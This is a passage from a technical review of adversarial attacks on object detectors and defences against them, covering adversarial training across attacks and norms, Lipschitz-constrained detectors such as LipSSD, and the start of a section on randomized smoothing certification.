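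This gives testers a simple check. If a detector scores lower under a weak attack than under a strong one, the strong attack has missed perturbations it was allowed to use. RobustDet fails this check. According to the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that RobustDet performs poorly when PGD runs for only two or three steps. Dong and colleagues' own tests did not include those step counts. If Cheng and colleagues used small steps, their result fits the failure that Li, Chen and Hu measured.

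Cheng and colleagues responded with a new detector, AIAD (Adversarial Intensity Aware Robust Detector), where "intensity" means the number of PGD steps, not ε. AIAD extends RobustDet's design with a discriminator that sorts images into clean, weakly attacked and strongly attacked, so each intensity gets its own kernels. Its training attack follows MTD's rule of keeping the more damaging of a classification and a regression attack. AIAD also drops SSD's batch normalisation layers. The survey reports that on COCO, AIAD beat MTD, CWAT and RobustDet on clean images and under classification, regression and class-wise attacks. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because AIAD still relies on a discriminator, the component that failed in RobustDet, and the survey describes no attack designed to mislead it. A third category narrows the gap between "clean" and "attacked",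 but an attacker with access to gradients can still search for images that get the wrong kernels.

Chen and colleagues plotted AP against attack budget for CWAT and the methods they compared it with, using ten-step PGD on PASCAL VOC. They did not give the values in a table or draw any conclusion from the curves about whether robustness carries over between budgets.

Winter and colleagues do give numbers. They took Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, both pre-trained on COCO, and fine-tuned them on attacked images from PASCAL VOC 2007. One of their attacks, EBAD, tries to make the detector mislabel an object. It combines several surrogate detectors and adjusts the weight of each by querying the loss of a victim model. EBAD suits a test of budgets because its ε is a strict L∞ limit. The budgets were 10, 30 and 50 on the 0–255 scale, all above the usual 8. The AP50 results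 were:

| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 32.7 | 28.1 |
| YOLOv3 | EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 39.3 |
| YOLOv3 | EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Clean images | 80.4 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 30.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | EBAD, ε = 10 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 63.7 | 55.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | EBAD, ε = 50 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 64.5 |

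Training at a budget of 50 works as well against attacks at 10 as training at 10 does. Robustness carries over less well to larger attack budgets. When the attack grows from 10 to 50, the YOLOv3 trained at 10 loses 31 points and the Faster R-CNN loses 17. Training at the larger budget lowers YOLOv3's score on clean images by 6.7 points, but Faster R-CNN's by only 1.8.

### Were these attacks aimed at the defended detectors?

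In the table, the YOLOv3 trained at ε = 50 scores 68.7 AP on clean images but 70.0 on images attacked at ε = 10. This is odd, because an attack computed to damage a particular detector should not improve its AP.

The likely explanation is that Winter and colleagues attacked the original, undefended detectors once and reused the images. They write that they generated adversarial examples "in a white-box configuration on the tested detector", where "the tested detector" could mean the defended model or just one with the same architecture. But they say they tested the defended detectors against the same set of attacks as in their earlier benchmark of undefended ones.

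Fine-tuning on clean PASCAL VOC images also raised YOLOv3's AP50 under the EBAD attack at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between training and test data, but AP50 on clean images stayed at 75.8, so the match can't have improved much. If the attacked images were fitted to the old parameters, any further training would move the detector away from those parameters and weaken the attack.

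The computing time required also gives reason to suspect that attacks were reused. OSFD, another of the paper's attacks, takes 44 seconds per image, or about 60 hours for the 4,952 test images on one graphics card. The paper reports more than 20 defended versions of YOLOv3, so running a new attack on each would have taken about two months on that card.

If the images were reused, the scores measure resistance to attacks that transfer from the detector's undefended predecessor. This threat is realistic, since an attacker may well download the public weights that a developer started from. But the scores don't measure white-box robustness, and a fresh PGD attack on the defended detector would probably do far more damage. Li, Chen and Hu's best Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC scored 32.2 under a white-box classification attack at 8/255. The Faster R-CNN above seems unlikely to score twice that against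 a white-box attacker with six times the budget.

Winter and colleagues also appear to have fixed the training images in advance, which standard adversarial training does not do. A detector trained on a fixed set may learn to ignore the particular perturbations that fooled its predecessor but still have new weaknesses. Comparing the rows is still useful because it shows when training on one attack helps a detector resist another.

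### Attacks with different aims

OSFD doesn't aim for one type of error. It suppresses the features that matter most to the detector and amplifies neighbouring ones, which produces false detections that transfer well between models. CAA is a mislabelling attack that exploits context, such as which objects tend to appear together. Winter and colleagues also used Phantom Sponges, the single perturbation that fills the image with phantom boxes. YOLOv3 had these AP50 scores, with OSFD computed on YOLOv3 in both training and testing:

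| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
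| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

A detector trained on EBAD does well against CAA, the other mislabelling attack, but scores 49.4 under OSFD. A detector trained on OSFD scores 53.5 under EBAD. For Faster R-CNN, these scores are 33.7 and 51.5 respectively.

A larger budget does not explain the detector's weakness to OSFD, whose perturbations were far smaller than those used in training. OSFD changed each pixel value by at most 7, at the resolution where it computes the image, while the EBAD training images had a budget of 50. Robustness at a larger budget guarantees robustness at a smaller one only if the detector withstands every perturbation within the larger budget, and a single mislabelling attack produces very few of those perturbations.

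Training on a mix of attacks closes most of the gap. Each original image appears in only one attacked version, so a mixed training set is no larger than the others. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised YOLOv3's AP50 by 11.3 points under EBAD, but lowered it by 0.2 points under OSFD and 0.5 on clean images. Faster R-CNN gained 10.6 points under EBAD and lost 1.6 under OSFD.

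Winter and colleagues favour the mix with 75% OSFD. The mix with 75% EBAD does better in its worst column, scoring 65.5 compared with 64.8, but a difference that small could be chance, and the 75% OSFD mix is more accurate on clean images.

Adding clean images to the training set reduces robustness, especially against attacks the detector hasn't been trained on. When only 25% of the training images carried CAA perturbations, YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 66.3 to 49.5 under CAA and from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD, while its clean AP50 rose by only two points. The gap between the two losses was larger for Faster R-CNN, which lost 6 points under CAA and 25 under OSFD.

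Robustness transfers much better between attacks that use PGD on different parts of the detection loss. Chen and colleagues' OWAT was not trained on the class-wise attack, but it scored 20.3 AP50 under that attack on PASCAL VOC, compared with 19.9 for CWAT, which was trained on it. On COCO, CWAT scored slightly higher, at 9.2 to OWAT's 7.4. These attacks search the same L∞ ball for perturbations that raise closely related losses, so a perturbation that raises one loss often raises the other.

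The choice of training loss can affect how well robustness carries over to other attacks. Chen and colleagues report that a detector trained only on the regression attack scored 14.6 under a ten-step classification attack, while one trained on the classification attack scored 23.6. The second detector also did better under the regression attack, scoring 33.4 compared with 27.9. The classification loss is therefore the better choice for a defender who can train on only one.

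Robustness is harder to extend to attacks on a different stage of the detector. Training on CAA, EBAD or OSFD raised YOLOv3's AP50 under Phantom Sponges by at most three points. AP50 had little room to improve because Phantom Sponges is designed to preserve the real detections, and AP doesn't measure the delay that the phantom boxes cause. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* lists only one defence aimed at such latency attacks. That defence, by Wang and colleagues, uses only the objectness loss during adversarial training, which concentrates the training on false objects in the background.

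Patches follow the same pattern. In *AdROD*, a detector trained on patches attached to people did noticeably worse when the object class and the patch type changed.

### Why robustness in one norm may not help in another

When a model is robust under one norm, the geometry of norm balls guarantees only a little robustness under another. Training could in principle achieve more, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data, a model can't be robust to both L∞ and L1 perturbations.

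Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a small mean of yη and variance 1. Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Another classifier adds up the weak features. For class +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

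An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 shifts every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong class. The average sum of the weak features drops from 200 to −200, and the second classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%. The first classifier is unaffected, because changing the strong feature from 1 to 0.96 doesn't change its sign. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 uses all of it on the strong feature, turning 1 into −1, which defeats the first classifier completely. The same budget could move the sum of the weak features by at most 2, so the second classifier is still right 97.6% of the time.

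No other way of combining the features avoids this. After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 still has a strong feature of +1 with probability 0.95, but its weak features now average −0.02. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input of class −1, that feature is also +1 with probability 0.95, and the weak features already average −0.02. The two inputs now have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore add up to at least 100%, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

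Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real images and don't prove that the conflict is inevitable in practice. In images, a similar conflict could plausibly arise when a detector can rely on either a few high-contrast pixels or a faint texture spread over the whole object. L∞ noise can overwhelm the texture, while a concentrated change can erase the high-contrast pixels.

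Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a milder conflict. The experiments used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, enough to turn almost eight values from black to white. A classifier trained on L∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate under L∞, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, was only 16.4%.

Training on L1 attacks transferred much better, and the classifier kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks. The largest L∞ ball that fits inside the L1 ball has a radius of only about 0.65/255, so the classifier withstood much larger L∞ perturbations than robustness within the L1 ball guarantees. The asymmetry may depend on the budgets, and other pairs could behave differently.

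### Training against several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to attack each training image under every norm. If Δ_p is the ball for norm p, a defender can train on the worst of the resulting perturbations or on all of them equally:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p}\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\max_{\delta \in \Delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

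Here n is the number of norms. The worst-case version matches an attacker who picks the most damaging norm for each image. The average version also lowers the loss under less damaging attacks. *RAMP* (2024), which studies classifiers under L1, L2 and L∞ together, notes that averaging generally preserves clean accuracy but gives lower union accuracy, because it doesn't penalise the worst case.

Tramèr and Boneh got these results on CIFAR-10:

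| Training attacks | Union accuracy | Average accuracy under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| L1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| L∞ and L1, average | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| L∞ and L1, worst case | 61.1% | 64.1% |

Separate classifiers reached 71.0% under L∞ and 66.2% under L1, so a single classifier could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2% if the two goals did not conflict. The best single classifier's union accuracy is about five points lower. It is close to that classifier's average accuracy, which means that most images are either safe under both attacks or vulnerable to both.

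Both strategies need a full attack for every norm, so three norms take about three times as much computation as one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the norms inside a single attack, in a method based on joint steepest descent:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. From that one gradient, work out the best step under each norm, and project each result back into that norm's ball.
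3. Compare the losses of these candidates and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from there, with all the norms again available.

Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), the perturbation is still zero, and the attack can take a step of size 0.5 in L∞, 1 in L2 or 1.5 in L1. To first order, these steps would raise the loss by 3.5, 5 and 6, so the attack takes the L1 step. It may choose another norm at the next step. The worst-case strategy runs each attack to the end before comparing them, so it can't switch norms partway through.

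L1 attacks need extra care because each steepest step changes only one value, so 20 steps would change at most 20 of the 270,000 values in a 300 × 300 image. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack instead changes all the values whose gradients are in a chosen top percentile. If that is the top 1%, each step changes about 2,700 values.

Training on several norms can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. It appeared robust to gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% once they added attacks that don't use gradients. The classifier had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack at the training budget can't raise them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a few of them, but the gradient below the threshold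 is zero, so PGD has no signal to follow. A test under a new norm therefore needs at least one attack that works without gradients.

A model defended against each norm separately might still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them, for example by using half of each budget. Combining them doesn't help against a linear model. If the full attacks would raise the loss by 4 and 6, half of each raises it by 5, which is less than the stronger attack alone. Mixing L∞ and L1 helped only a little against Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 classifier, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

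Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts was more damaging. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the classifiers had trained on both kinds of change. This matters for detectors because cameras and objects often move. In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues train detectors on a different combination, a patch plus faint noise over the whole image.

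Applying multi-norm training to detectors raises further problems. The classifiers trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their attacked training images, so their remaining errors came from poor generalisation. Detection datasets are small, which would probably make generalisation worse, so a backbone trained against several norms on ImageNet might be a better starting point. Li, Chen and Hu's recipe also relies on free adversarial training to keep the computation manageable, and Tramèr and Boneh found it unclear how to extend that method to a union of attacks.

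Scoring is also less straightforward, because AP ranks detections across the whole test set and so has no direct equivalent of union accuracy, which counts the images a model classifies correctly under every attack. A tester could keep the perturbation with the highest loss for each image and compute AP on the resulting set. The lowest AP from any single attack would overstate robustness, since an attacker can use an L∞ perturbation on one image and an L1 perturbation on another.

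Winter and colleagues' results include a rough test across norms, because Phantom Sponges limits its perturbation in L2 while EBAD uses L∞. Training on Phantom Sponges raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 under EBAD from 38.0 to 46.2 at ε = 10, and from 30.2 to 33.9 at ε = 50. The attacks also have different objectives, and Phantom Sponges adds the same perturbation to every image, so the difference in norm may not be what limited the gain.

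## Can the network's sensitivity be limited by design?

Adversarial training makes a detector robust mainly to attacks like the ones it trained on. Another approach limits how much the network's output can change when the image changes slightly, whichever loss the attacker tries to raise. *LipSSD*, by Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, does this for SSD without training on attacked images. On PASCAL VOC, AP50 under an L2 classification attack rises from 1.8 to 16.6, but clean AP50 falls from 78.7 to 56.6. Performance on clean images falls much less on two datasets of roads and runways.

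### How far can the output move?

The Lipschitz constant of a network g is the smallest number L for which

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every image x and every perturbation δ. A network is 1-Lipschitz if this constant is at most 1, so its output never moves farther than its input. Ordinary detectors are much more sensitive. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, measured how strongly YOLOv8 responds to small changes in hazy images. Its sensitivity was nearly ten times that of a network that removes haze, which ranged from 1 to 3.5.

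Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies its two input values by 3 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. The layers' constants are 3 and 2, so the bound is 6. Together the layers multiply the values by 1.5 and 2, so the true constant is only 2. In a deep network this gap can become so large that the bound is useless.

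If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants cannot exceed 1, however many layers there are. In a two-layer example, the first layer rotates its input (x₁, x₂) into (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂), and the second layer keeps the first value and halves the other. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. The first layer turns it into (0.5, 0), and the second layer leaves it unchanged. The perturbation (−0.4, 0.3) has the same length, but the first layer turns it into (0, 0.5) and the second layer shrinks it to (0, 0.25).

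A small constant doesn't make a classifier robust by itself. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing all of a classifier's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing a single prediction, so the same attacks still work. What matters is the margin M between the top score and the runner-up, relative to L. An attacker with budget ε can move the list of scores by at most Lε. The best use of that movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by Lε/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2·Lε. The label is therefore safe if

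$$M > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but an L2 perturbation of about 0.07 eliminates it. The 1-Lipschitz network's label is guaranteed for perturbations up to 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

A network can also be robust without a small Lipschitz constant L. L is the network's worst-case sensitivity over all possible inputs, and the network might be very sensitive only on inputs that look nothing like photographs. This is why adversarial training can work without controlling L.

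### Spectral normalisation and its side effect

The simplest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weight matrix W by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then its transpose, and rescaling it to length 1, until it points in the direction that W stretches most. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that one round per training update was enough, because each update can start from the previous vector.

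Dividing a layer's weights by its largest stretch also shrinks every other direction. A layer that stretches two directions by 2 and 0.5 stretches them by 1 and 0.25 after normalisation. Ten such layers shrink a signal in the weaker direction to about a millionth of its size. Gradients pass back through the same layers and shrink too, so the network learns slowly and ends up less sensitive than the constraint allows.

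ReLU, the usual activation function, makes this worse because it sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradients. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that layers with a spectral norm of at most 1, combined with ReLU or similar activations, can't even represent the absolute value |x|. They proposed GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups. With groups of two, (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient.

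A network with GroupSort can compute |x| in two layers. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort reorders this as (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and the second layer, with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2, returns exactly |x|. If ReLU replaces GroupSort and both final weights are 1/√2, the network returns |x|/2, which has half the slope.

The weights need a similar remedy. In an orthogonal matrix every singular value is 1, so no direction shrinks. Björck's method moves a matrix M towards the nearest orthogonal one by repeating

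$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}M M^{\top} M$$

Each step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89 and then 0.98 over five steps. The method is differentiable, so it can run inside the network during training.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because the same small kernel acts on overlapping parts of the image. For most layers, LipSSD reshapes the kernel into a matrix, applies Björck's method, and scales the result to make the convolution 1-Lipschitz. The convolution is still only roughly orthogonal. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, found that this method still pushed many singular values towards zero during training. Their exactly orthogonal convolutions kept all of them at 1. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 36/255, their larger classifier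 had 58.3% provable accuracy, compared with 53.6% for spectral normalisation, and was also more accurate on clean images.

### Which parts of SSD are constrained?

Lébé and colleagues chose SSD because it consists mostly of operations they could constrain. DETR relies on self-attention, which multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input itself. Its sensitivity can therefore grow without limit, like the slope of x², so self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. They also considered the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN and some YOLO modules harder to constrain.

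LipSSD constrains the backbone, SSD's extra feature layers and the classification head. It replaces ReLU with GroupSort and most max-pooling with L2 pooling, which outputs the Euclidean length of the values in each window. One max-pooling layer remains because its 3 × 3 windows overlap. Each input value can affect nine outputs, so this layer may enlarge a perturbation by a factor of up to √9 = 3. The network also has no batch normalisation. *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of Lipschitz layers, leaves it out because it "destroys Lipschitz control". Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a perturbation ten times larger.

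The box-regression head is unconstrained. A classifier only needs the correct score to be the highest, so scaling down all its scores doesn't change its predictions. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz classifier to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. A box head, however, has to output actual distances. If two images are 0.5 apart in L2 but their correct box offsets are 2 apart, no 1-Lipschitz network can get both right. Lébé and colleagues call the expressive power of Lipschitz networks for regression an open question.

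Earlier attempts give little guidance. *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2020) applied spectral normalisation and GroupSort to RetinaNet, but tested it on noise and blur, not attacks. *1-Lipschitz Layers Beyond Classification* (Tran, 2024) spectrally normalised an entire small SSD, which got an AP of zero on house numbers. The cause might be the unsuitable box head, weak gradients or poor training settings.

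SLipSSD is a looser version for harder datasets. It multiplies the output of each convolution by √(fan-out/fan-in), which is about 1.4 for a layer that doubles the number of channels. These factors would multiply to about 18 along SSD's backbone, which goes from the image's 3 channels to 1,024. The Lipschitz bound grows by the same factor, so SLipSSD should be more accurate on clean images but less robust.

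### One number trades accuracy for robustness

LipSSD's classification loss has a temperature τ:

$$L_{cls}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{CE}(\tau f(x),\, y)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and f(x) is the list of class scores. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 0.5. With τ = 1, this lead gives the correct class a probability of 62%, so training keeps pushing for a wider margin. A 1-Lipschitz network can widen it only by moving the decision boundary away from the typical examples, which may put unusual ones on the wrong side. With τ = 10, the same lead gives a probability of 99.3%, so training concentrates on examples that are still wrong. Raising τ therefore favours accuracy over robustness.

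Multiplying the scores by the temperature τ also multiplies their Lipschitz constant by τ, so choosing τ is equivalent to choosing the constant. *LiST* (2026) describes the same link for classifiers, but its temperature divides the scores, so a higher temperature means a lower constant.

Lébé and colleagues trained SLipSSD on PASCAL VOC at several temperatures τ. Lowering τ reduced clean AP50 but raised AP50 under attack, including under the regression attack, even though τ appears only in the classification loss. They suggest that τ changes the features the backbone learns, which both heads use. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that a detector's robustness depends heavily on its backbone.

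### Results under L2 attacks

The tests use the classification and regression attacks with 40 PGD steps, DAG with 100 steps, and a family of attacks called TOG with 50. TOG has separate versions that add false objects (fabrication), hide real ones (vanishing) or change their labels (mislabelling). KITTI contains road scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. LARD contains simulated views from aircraft approaching a runway, which is usually very small in the image. The AP50 results were:

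| Dataset and L2 budget | Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VOC, ε = 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 | 7.0 |
| VOC, ε = 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 | 25.7 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
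| KITTI, ε = 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 | – | – |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 | – | – |
| LARD, ε = 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 | – | – |

Both constrained detectors beat the ordinary SSD under every attack without training on any of them, which is the main advantage of limiting sensitivity directly. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the attack. On PASCAL VOC, LipSSD keeps 92% of its clean AP50 under the mislabelling attack but only 29% under the classification attack. An attacker can choose either attack, so the lower AP50, 16.6, is the fairest summary of LipSSD's robustness on that dataset.

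Part of the 22-point drop on clean PASCAL VOC images may come from the lack of pre-training rather than from the constraint itself. SSD normally starts from a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, but LipSSD can't load those weights because they aren't orthogonal. Zhang and Wang trained an SSD from scratch, and it reached only 72.1 on clean images.

KITTI gives the most encouraging results, but the attack there is much weaker. The budget is a third of the one on PASCAL VOC, and the images have almost 12 times as many values, so even the ordinary SSD keeps 22.9 AP50. At ε = 3, LipSSD scores 48.9 under the regression attack and 64.9 under the vanishing attack, compared with 7.0 and 1.6 for SSD. SLipSSD falls behind LipSSD at this budget, scoring 43.2 under the vanishing attack. Under the fabrication attack, it scores 25.0, compared with 46.3 for LipSSD and 5.7 for SSD.

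On LARD, the constraint barely reduces performance on clean images, but attacks at ε = 1 still lower AP50 to about 20. The attacked scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen images, because attacking all 52,000 test images at this resolution would take too long.

Lébé and colleagues got similar results with FCOS, so the benefit isn't specific to SSD. On KITTI at ε = 1, their constrained version, LipFCOS, scored 74.7 on clean images and 69.0 under the classification attack, compared with 78.7 and 35.1 for ordinary FCOS. On LARD it lost almost eight points on clean images, but its worst score under attack was 37.4, above LipSSD's 20.3.

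These results are empirical, and the paper gives the number of attack steps but not the step size, which mattered greatly for RobustDet. LipSSD is less likely to fail in the same way, because it has no discriminator to mislead and its layers are designed to preserve gradients. Repeating the tests with several step sizes and with perturbations transferred from other detectors would show whether it does.

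### Does it add anything to adversarial training?

Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with MTD, which trains on the more damaging of a classification and a regression attack. They adapted MTD to L2, apparently with a training budget of 1, and tested on PASCAL VOC at ε = 5:

| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
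| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 15.1 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 20.3 |

With MTD, SLipSSD does slightly worse than SSD on the two attacks used in training and better on the other four. The paper highlights a gain of "up to 15 points" on unseen attacks, but that figure is for the mislabelling attack, and the other three gains range from 1.6 to 5.2 points. SLipSSD with MTD is slightly worse when each model faces the attack that damages it most, scoring 13.2 compared with 15.1 for SSD with MTD. Adding SLipSSD is therefore useful against a single attack not used in training, but there is no sign that it helps against an attacker who can try all six.

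Adversarial training is also the stronger of the two methods when each is used alone. SSD with MTD has about the same clean AP50 as SLipSSD but is far more robust. Under the classification attack, it scores 16.8 at ε = 5, about the same as LipSSD's 16.6 at the smaller budget of ε = 3, and it scores 7.5 points higher than LipSSD on clean images.

The combination would have looked better in every column against a version of SSD with batch normalisation, trained by the original MTD procedure. That version reached only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the classification attack. The better baseline removed batch normalisation and seems to have used a different optimiser as well, so it isn't clear which change helped more.

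### What would it take to get a guarantee?

LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at normal speed, because developers can store the final weights as ordinary convolutions. The lack of pre-trained weights is a bigger problem, since it rules out the robust ImageNet backbones that helped adversarial training most. Lébé and colleagues suggest pre-training a 1-Lipschitz backbone on ImageNet. SSD dates from 2015, and nobody has shown that the method works on a current detector.

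LipSSD also has no certificate, even though the margin formula above provides one for classifiers. The formula could guarantee the label of a single default box, but only with a large margin. The overlapping pooling layer makes the bound 3 for boxes predicted after it, so a guarantee at ε = 3 would need a margin of √2 × 3 × 3 ≈ 12.7.

A detection also has to be in the right place, and the unconstrained box head gives no limit on how far its coordinates can move. Even a known limit would protect small objects less than large ones. Moving a box sideways by 4 pixels lowers its IoU with the original to 0.92 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.43 if it is 10 pixels wide.

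NMS is another obstacle. ShiftAttack shows that a change in scores can make NMS keep a bad box instead of a good one. If the good box has a confidence of 0.80 and the bad one 0.79, lowering the good box's score by 0.02 is enough. A proof would have to rule out every such reversal among thousands of candidates, as well as any background box rising above the confidence threshold.

A certificate is also valid only if its Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm, which makes the guarantee too strong. Brau and colleagues describe flawed software that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

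Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, avoids most of these problems because it has no boxes to place or suppress. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an attacker must divide a limited change in the output among the pixels. If each pixel's label is safe up to a radius of 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change at most (0.1/0.05)² = 4 pixels. On 1024 × 1024 street scenes, the network is guaranteed to label 81.8% of pixels correctly at ε = 0.1, and computing this guarantee takes about 0.1 seconds per image.

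The same argument could bound how many of SSD's default boxes change label, but a single changed box can still make NMS delete a correct one. A convolutional detector without NMS would avoid this problem, though its designers would still have to limit how far a perturbation can move the boxes.

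## What can randomized smoothing guarantee within an L2 budget?

LipSSD has no certificate because its box head is unconstrained and NMS can turn a small change in scores into a different box. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the whole detector as a black box. The defender runs it on many noisy copies of an image, combines the outputs, and derives a guarantee from how closely they agree. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified object detector, built this way. On COCO, its smoothed YOLOv3 has a certified AP50 of about 4.2 against L2 perturbations up to 0.36. Clean AP50 is about 32, compared with 48.7 without smoothing, and each image takes 2,000 detector runs. No later work appears to have raised the certified figure.

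### Smoothing a classifier

Randomized smoothing is easiest to understand for a classifier. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. An attacker may shift the image by up to ε in L2 before the defender adds the noise. The noisy copies of the clean and attacked images form two clouds of points whose centres are at most ε apart. If ε is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is common in one must also be common in the other.

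Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, state the exact bound, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues. If a share p of the noisy copies gets a certain label on the clean image, then on the attacked image the share is at least

$$p_\varepsilon = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

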